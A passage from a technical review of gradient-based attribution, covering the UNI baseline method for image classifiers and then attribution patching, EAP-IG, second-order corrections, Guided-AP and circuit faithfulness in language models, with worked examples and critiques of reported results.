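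Suppose the model has two classes, the search starts at x, and the gradient of the class probability p keeps its direction over this short distance. The search then moves straight against the gradient, so x minus the baseline is 0.25 × ∇p/‖∇p‖. IG multiplies each entry of this difference by that pixel's average slope, so every pixel's score is proportional to (∂p/∂xᵢ)². In this case, UNI ranks pixels in the same order as a map of squared gradients, and no score can be negative.

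### Results for UNI

The paper compares UNI with IG and several other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. The table here covers four of them. It omits ResNet-18 and the transformer Swin because the paper's two attack tables have identical rows for them, probably a copying error. The figures after ± are spreads, presumably standard deviations across images. The paper gives no spreads for the attacks.

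| Test | Method | VGG-16 | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path monotonicity | UNI | 0.94 ± 0.29 | 0.95 ± 0.26 | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.40 |
| | IG | 0.69 ± 0.47 | 0.28 ± 0.62 | 0.76 ± 0.38 | 0.71 ± 0.40 |
| MuFidelity | UNI | 0.18 ± 0.14 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.12 | 0.15 ± 0.11 |
| | IG | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.07 |
| Insertion | UNI | 0.56 ± 0.34 | 0.64 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.23 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
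| | IG | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.13 | 0.21 ± 0.11 | 0.32 ± 0.11 |
| Rank correlation after attack | UNI | 0.290 | 0.302 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| | IG | 0.143 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Top 1,000 pixels kept after attack | UNI | 35.7% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| | IG | 25.5% | 17.4% | 15.0% | 17.1% |

Path monotonicity is the rank correlation between α and the model's confidence, and it equals 1 if confidence rises all the way from the baseline to the input. UNI searches for a nearby image with low confidence, so high monotonicity mainly shows that the search worked, not that the scores are right. For example, the straight path for x₁² − x₂² is perfectly monotone, although its scores partly cancel.

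The MuFidelity results are weaker than they look because the paper averages the absolute values of the correlations. If the signed correlations were normally distributed around zero, their absolute values would have a standard deviation of about 0.76 times their mean. That ratio is between 0.72 and 0.86 for the eight MuFidelity entries in the table, so the results are compatible with scores that predict the wrong direction as often as the right one. Signed averages would show whether they do. Guided IG also did better than UNI on ConvNeXt, with 0.18 ± 0.15.

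The insertion results are better evidence for UNI. Its average score was well above IG's on all six networks, but its spread was often larger, so the advantage was less consistent from image to image. The test also favors UNI, because UNI finds pixels that easily change the model's confidence and insertion measures that same model's confidence. Guided IG has a similar advantage when it is tested on the model used to choose its path.

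UNI's maps also changed less than IG's under attack. But the attack took a single step, and a stronger one could search for images that disrupt both the baseline search and the integration. A rank correlation of about 0.3 means the attack changed the ranking of the pixels considerably.

### What a nearby baseline explains

IG explains why the model's output differs between the input and the baseline. If the two images look the same, the scores show how an almost invisible change affected the output. They don't show how the object's presence contributed to the prediction.

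For example, let

f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20πx₂)

at the input (1, 1). Lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the output by 1, while lowering x₂ to 0 has no effect. From a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 1 and 0 on every path. Now move the baseline to a point only 0.025 from the input, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. This direction is almost entirely along x₂, because the ripple is steep. The scores become 0.004 and 0.100, so x₂ gets 96% of the total.

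Both sets of scores are correct. The first is useful for finding which feature accounts for the output, and the second for finding the change to which the model is most sensitive. A user who asks why the model recognized a boat in a photograph usually wants the first.

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* argues that the baseline should be close to the input because a path can't pass smoothly from the absence to the presence of features if its ends are too far apart, and because a short path with little curvature needs fewer integration steps. It also cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret about weak dependence, which ties the scores to the model's local linear behaviour. For piecewise-linear models, weak dependence is compatible with completeness only if the baseline and the input lie in the same connected region.

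That result supports a nearby baseline only for users who want weak dependence. If the whole path lies in one linear region, the gradient is constant, and IG multiplies the gradient at the input by the change in each feature. Averaging gradients along the path, which made IG useful for saturated models, then has no effect. The argument about smooth transitions has a similar problem, because the object stays visible along UNI's whole path.

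The user's choice of distance is also an assumption, although the paper says that UNI eliminates all assumptions except the model's own bias. In the ripple example, changing the distance changes which feature ranks first. Reporting maps for several distances would show whether the ranking depends on this choice.

The experiments don't show how much the unlearning step contributes. The closest comparison is with Adversarial Gradient Integration, which also starts from adversarial images. Its insertion score was 0.47 ± 0.08 on VGG-16, where UNI scored 0.56 ± 0.34, and 0.43 ± 0.09 on ViT-B/16, where UNI scored 0.71 ± 0.24. But the two methods also use different paths. Running IG from an ordinary adversarial image at a distance of 0.25 would test the unlearning step separately.

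## Curvature and gradient attribution inside language models

Researchers also use gradient attribution to estimate which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. We can check these estimates by changing one component, rerunning the model and measuring the effect, whereas there are no agreed correct scores for an image's pixels.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

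Each layer of a transformer language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of neurons. Activation patching measures the effect of one such component by replacing its activation (its output values) with its activation for a different prompt and rerunning the rest of the model.

A common test is indirect-object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". A corrupted prompt changes one of the names, so that "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. Let M be a metric such as the log-probability of "Mary", a the head's activation on the clean prompt, and a + δ its activation on the corrupted prompt. With everything else fixed, the head's effect is

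Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Measuring every component this way takes one run per component. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. It also has 32,491 edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, by the count that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

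Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

The integration path here is the straight line between the two activations. The integral of the gradient along this path equals Δ exactly, but attribution patching uses only the gradient at the clean end. Since only one component changes, there is no total to divide between features.

For example, suppose a head adds a number a to the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", and no other answer is possible. The log-probability of "Mary" is then M(a) = −log(1 + exp(−a)). If a is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, activation patching gives M(−1) − M(3) = −1.265. The slope at 3 is 0.047 and δ is −4, so attribution patching gives −0.190, about 15% of the true effect. This estimate is too small because the model is confident at a = 3, so the log-probability is saturated there. If we instead start from the corrupted activation, the slope is 0.731 and the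 estimate is 2.92, more than twice the true rise of 1.265.

### Early comparisons with measured effects

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with measured effects in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. Across the model's edges, the R² was only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

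That inference doesn't follow. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so given the slope, the ratio was about 1.02. The estimates and the measured effects therefore varied by almost the same amount, and the slope was low because they correlated weakly.

Syed and colleagues also moved the activation of one outlying edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric followed a concave curve, rising slightly but less and less steeply, so the slope at the start predicted too large a rise. The two-name example is also concave, but there the metric falls, so the slope at the start predicts too small a fall.

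They found the same shape for other outliers, all of which were edges that start at the embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) found important edges even though its estimates were inaccurate. It ranks edges by the absolute size of their estimates and keeps the top ones as a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had already described, although ACDC tests edges by activation patching. But Syed and colleagues point out that circuits found by people are an imperfect reference.

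### Integrating between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the edge from component u to component v the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), with k from 1 to m.

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the prompts' embeddings, L is the negative of the metric, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient with respect to v's input. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.

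Averaging helps when the gradient on the clean prompt is close to zero, as in the two-name example. It also works with metrics such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal output. This divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and EAP can't use it.

EAP-IG integrates along a path between the two prompts, so all the components change together. This lets it score every edge in five passes, but its scores wouldn't converge to the activation-patching effects even with unlimited steps, because activation patching holds the other components at their clean values. Integration gives the exact effect of one head only if that head's activation is moved alone, which requires a separate set of passes for each head.

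Three other methods change the backward pass instead:

- AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, treats the attention softmax separately and changes the backward pass to reduce errors from contributions that cancel.
- RelP replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, which conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next.
- GIM corrects the gradient through softmax and normalization. When one attention weight falls, the softmax raises the others, which can hide the first one's importance from the ordinary gradient.

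### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion, as we did for inputs. Write H for the Hessian of M with respect to the component's activation at a. Then

Δ − ∇M(a)·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the path, the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6 in absolute value. The second-order correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate. Software can compute this term without building the whole Hessian. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ and differentiates the result, which gives the vector Hδ. Half the dot product of Hδ with δ is the correction. The whole computation takes one forward and two backward passes.

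For large patches, the remainder can exceed the correction. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into K equal steps and add up a corrected estimate for each:

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], where aₖ = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

The remainder in each step is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). There are K steps, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), and doubling the number of steps divides this bound by four. The table shows the method's results on the two-name example, where L₃ is 0.096.

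| Method | Estimate | Error | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | −1.265 | 0 | |
| Attribution patching | −0.190 | 1.075 | |
| Corrected, one step | −0.551 | 0.714 | 1.026 |
| Corrected, two steps | −1.116 | 0.148 | 0.257 |
| Corrected, five steps | −1.246 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The midpoint rule achieves the same rate of improvement using only gradients. Its error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), a quarter of the bound above, and each step needs one backward pass instead of two. In the example, five midpoint gradients give −1.261, an error of 0.004.

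### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|),

the size of the correction relative to the estimate. A higher score means a less reliable estimate. Let α = L₃‖δ‖³/(3|δᵀHδ|), the largest possible remainder relative to the correction. If α is below 1, the true error divided by the estimate lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R.

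One example is a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names in the IOI task. Its measured effect is 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174, and the one-step correction raises this only to 0.404. The head ranks 7th by measured effect, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the warning threshold of 0.3. The score correctly marks the estimate as unreliable but understates the error, which is 3.4 times the estimate.

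In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang recommend calculating the score R for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. This saves almost no computation for the one-step correction, because calculating R already requires δᵀHδ, and the correction is half of that. The score is more useful for deciding which components to correct in multiple steps or measure directly.

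### Accuracy on the most important heads

The main experiments compare estimates with activation patching on attention heads in several models. The measure is top-5 relative error, which is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of the measured effects.

Besides IOI, the tasks include factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one already in the prompt. For these two tasks, the corrupted prompt has a random token in the third position. The table gives errors in percent for ten of the paper's fourteen combinations of model and task. Here, IG moves one head's activation at a time, with 10 steps.

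| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
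| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

The correction works well for IOI in three of the four models shown. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for a quadratic approximation. On the factual tasks, large errors remain even after five steps.

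According to the paper's text, the one-step correction reduces top-5 error on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but only one of the fourteen combinations reaches 72%, and the median reduction is about 26%. That one combination is Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, where the error falls from 7.41% to 0.62%. This result is doubtful because, according to a note to the table, the task is incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers.

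The 72% to 90% range matches a different measure, the median error over all heads. For Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the correction reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% but the top-5 error only from 68.65% to 65.58%, so it helped the typical head much more than the most important heads. The reduction of up to 82% given in the paper's introduction does match the table, where it is the five-step result for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI.

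Curvature along the path does not easily explain the errors that remain on the factual tasks. As the number of steps grows, both IG and the multi-step correction should converge to the measured effect. In the three factual rows with both results, the two methods agree to within about half a percentage point, but both are far from the measured effects. For Pythia-410M on IOI, raising the number of IG steps from 10 to 35 increased the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Something other than too few steps probably kept these errors high.

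### Interactions and the cost of the correction

Interactions between components could be one cause. The paper's appendix describes computing the correction for all components at once, from a single product of the full Hessian and the full list of changes. Component i then receives

½ δᵢᵀ(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + …)

but the correction for changing component i alone is only ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. The other terms describe how components interact.

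If M = a₁a₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, changing either one alone has no effect on M, and attribution patching correctly gives zero for both. The correction from the combined calculation adds ½ to each score, which makes both estimates wrong.

Calculating each correction separately avoids this problem but removes most of the advantage over activation patching. An isolated one-step correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes per component, whereas activation patching needs a single forward pass per component and gives the exact answer. (The clean and corrupted runs are shared among all components.)

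The same objection applies to the paper's comparison with IG on large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B, because each of the model's 1,024 heads needs 10 forward and backward passes per prompt. Activation patching, which they had to run anyway to calculate the errors in their table, needs about a tenth as many forward passes and no backward passes.

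### Curvature in the neuron and in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence comes from MLP neurons, each of which computes a pre-activation z and outputs f(z), where f is a smooth activation function such as GELU. The magnitude of the whole metric's second derivative, |d²M/dz²|, was 2 to 66 times larger than |f″(z)|, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction produced errors of more than 750%.

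This comparison leaves out a factor. If N is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, then M = N(f(z)), and the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = N″ f′(z)² + N′ f″(z).

The neuron's own curvature is multiplied by N′, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. This slope differs between neurons. The weak correlation could therefore occur whichever term is larger, and a correction that omits N′ has the wrong scale.

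Other results in the paper suggest that the neuron's own curvature causes most of the error. Changing z to z′ before the activation function has exactly the same effect as changing f(z) to f(z′) after it. But the gradient estimates differ:

- before the activation function, N′ f′(z)(z′ − z)
- after the activation function, N′ (f(z′) − f(z))

Only the first replaces f with a straight line. The table gives the median errors in percent.

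| Model | Before the activation function | Before, with one-step correction | After the activation function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 | 6.2 |

Moving the estimate to the other side of the activation function removed more error than the second-order correction did, and it requires no second derivatives. So for neurons, a local fix works if it includes N′.

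The conclusion about the rest of the network is sounder for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its attention calculation. The model then multiplies this output by a matrix and adds the result to a running total. Both operations are linear, so all the curvature must come from later layers or the final softmax. In the two-name example, too, the head is linear and all the curvature comes from the softmax.

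### Learning corrections from exact measurements

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang measure some of the errors and use them to estimate the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on two patterns. Many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task.

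For a single prompt, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and measure a few from each group by activation patching.
3. Find the median error in this sample.
4. Spend the rest of the budget measuring the components with the largest estimates, and add the median error to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

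Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements for each layer of 14,336 neurons. They compared it with using the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% for Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% for Qwen3-32B.

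The sample has to represent the unmeasured components. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift almost doubled the error on IOI and subject–verb agreement. Those components evidently have different errors from the rest.

The correction makes the estimates of many small effects more accurate, but it helps less with finding important neurons. It adds the same number to all the unmeasured estimates, which leaves their order unchanged, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Whether the correction saves time depends on the task. On IOI, direct measurement alone took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, while Guided-AP reached 0.94% in 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, direct measurement reached the 1% target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds.

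To estimate a component's average effect over many prompts, Guided-AP measures errors on some earlier prompts and adds their average to later estimates. On factual completion, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without measurements on the new prompts. But on IOI, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to biased selection, because they had chosen to measure the components whose estimates were large on the earlier prompts.

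They also tried learning the average correction from second derivatives instead of exact measurements. Random combinations of changes to all the components give estimates of each δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, with noise from interactions between components. On factual completion, this lowered the error by 46%, less than exact measurements did. Part of the difference may come from the noise and part from the higher-order remainder, which second derivatives at the clean activation can't capture. But the second-derivative correction improved the Qwen2.5 IOI averages, which corrections from exact measurements had made worse.

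### Accurate components and faithful circuits

All these comparisons concern the effect of changing one component. Researchers often want to know instead whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. To test this, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but replace every edge outside the circuit with its activation from the corrupted prompt. They score the circuit's faithfulness as

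(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the metric with these replacements, b is the full model's metric on clean prompts and b′ is its metric on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts.

A circuit chosen by the exact effects of single edges may not be faithful. The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is again an example, with both components at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing either component alone from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a circuit chosen by exact effects could leave out both, and its output would then be 0 instead of 1. IG gives each component a score of ½, so a circuit chosen by IG scores could keep both.

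This may help explain why EAP-IG often finds more faithful circuits than EAP even though its estimates of single effects aren't consistently more accurate. Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all of them. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

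EAP and EAP-IG had mixed results compared with activation patching, which measures effects exactly. On IOI, circuits based on exact effects soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. But in a task about word categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, which circuits based on exact effects did not match. Hanna and colleagues caution that this circuit may have left out important heads that lower performance, since a circuit can reach a faithfulness of 1 without them.

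Zhang and Wang tested whether their correction improves circuits as well as individual estimates. The table shows how far the behaviour of circuits of various sizes differed from the full model's, so lower values are better. MCQA and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tasks. The corrections here use isolated scores for each edge.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
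| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction produced better circuits than EAP in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where its circuits were less faithful even though it had cut the top-5 error for heads from 16.5% to 6.6%. However, the circuit test ranks edges, not heads.

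Circuits also depend heavily on the attribution method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the methods found circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

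Disabling an EAP-IG circuit of this kind lowered accuracy on its own task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Li and Subramani found that circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent from example to example. With EAP-IG, typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples.
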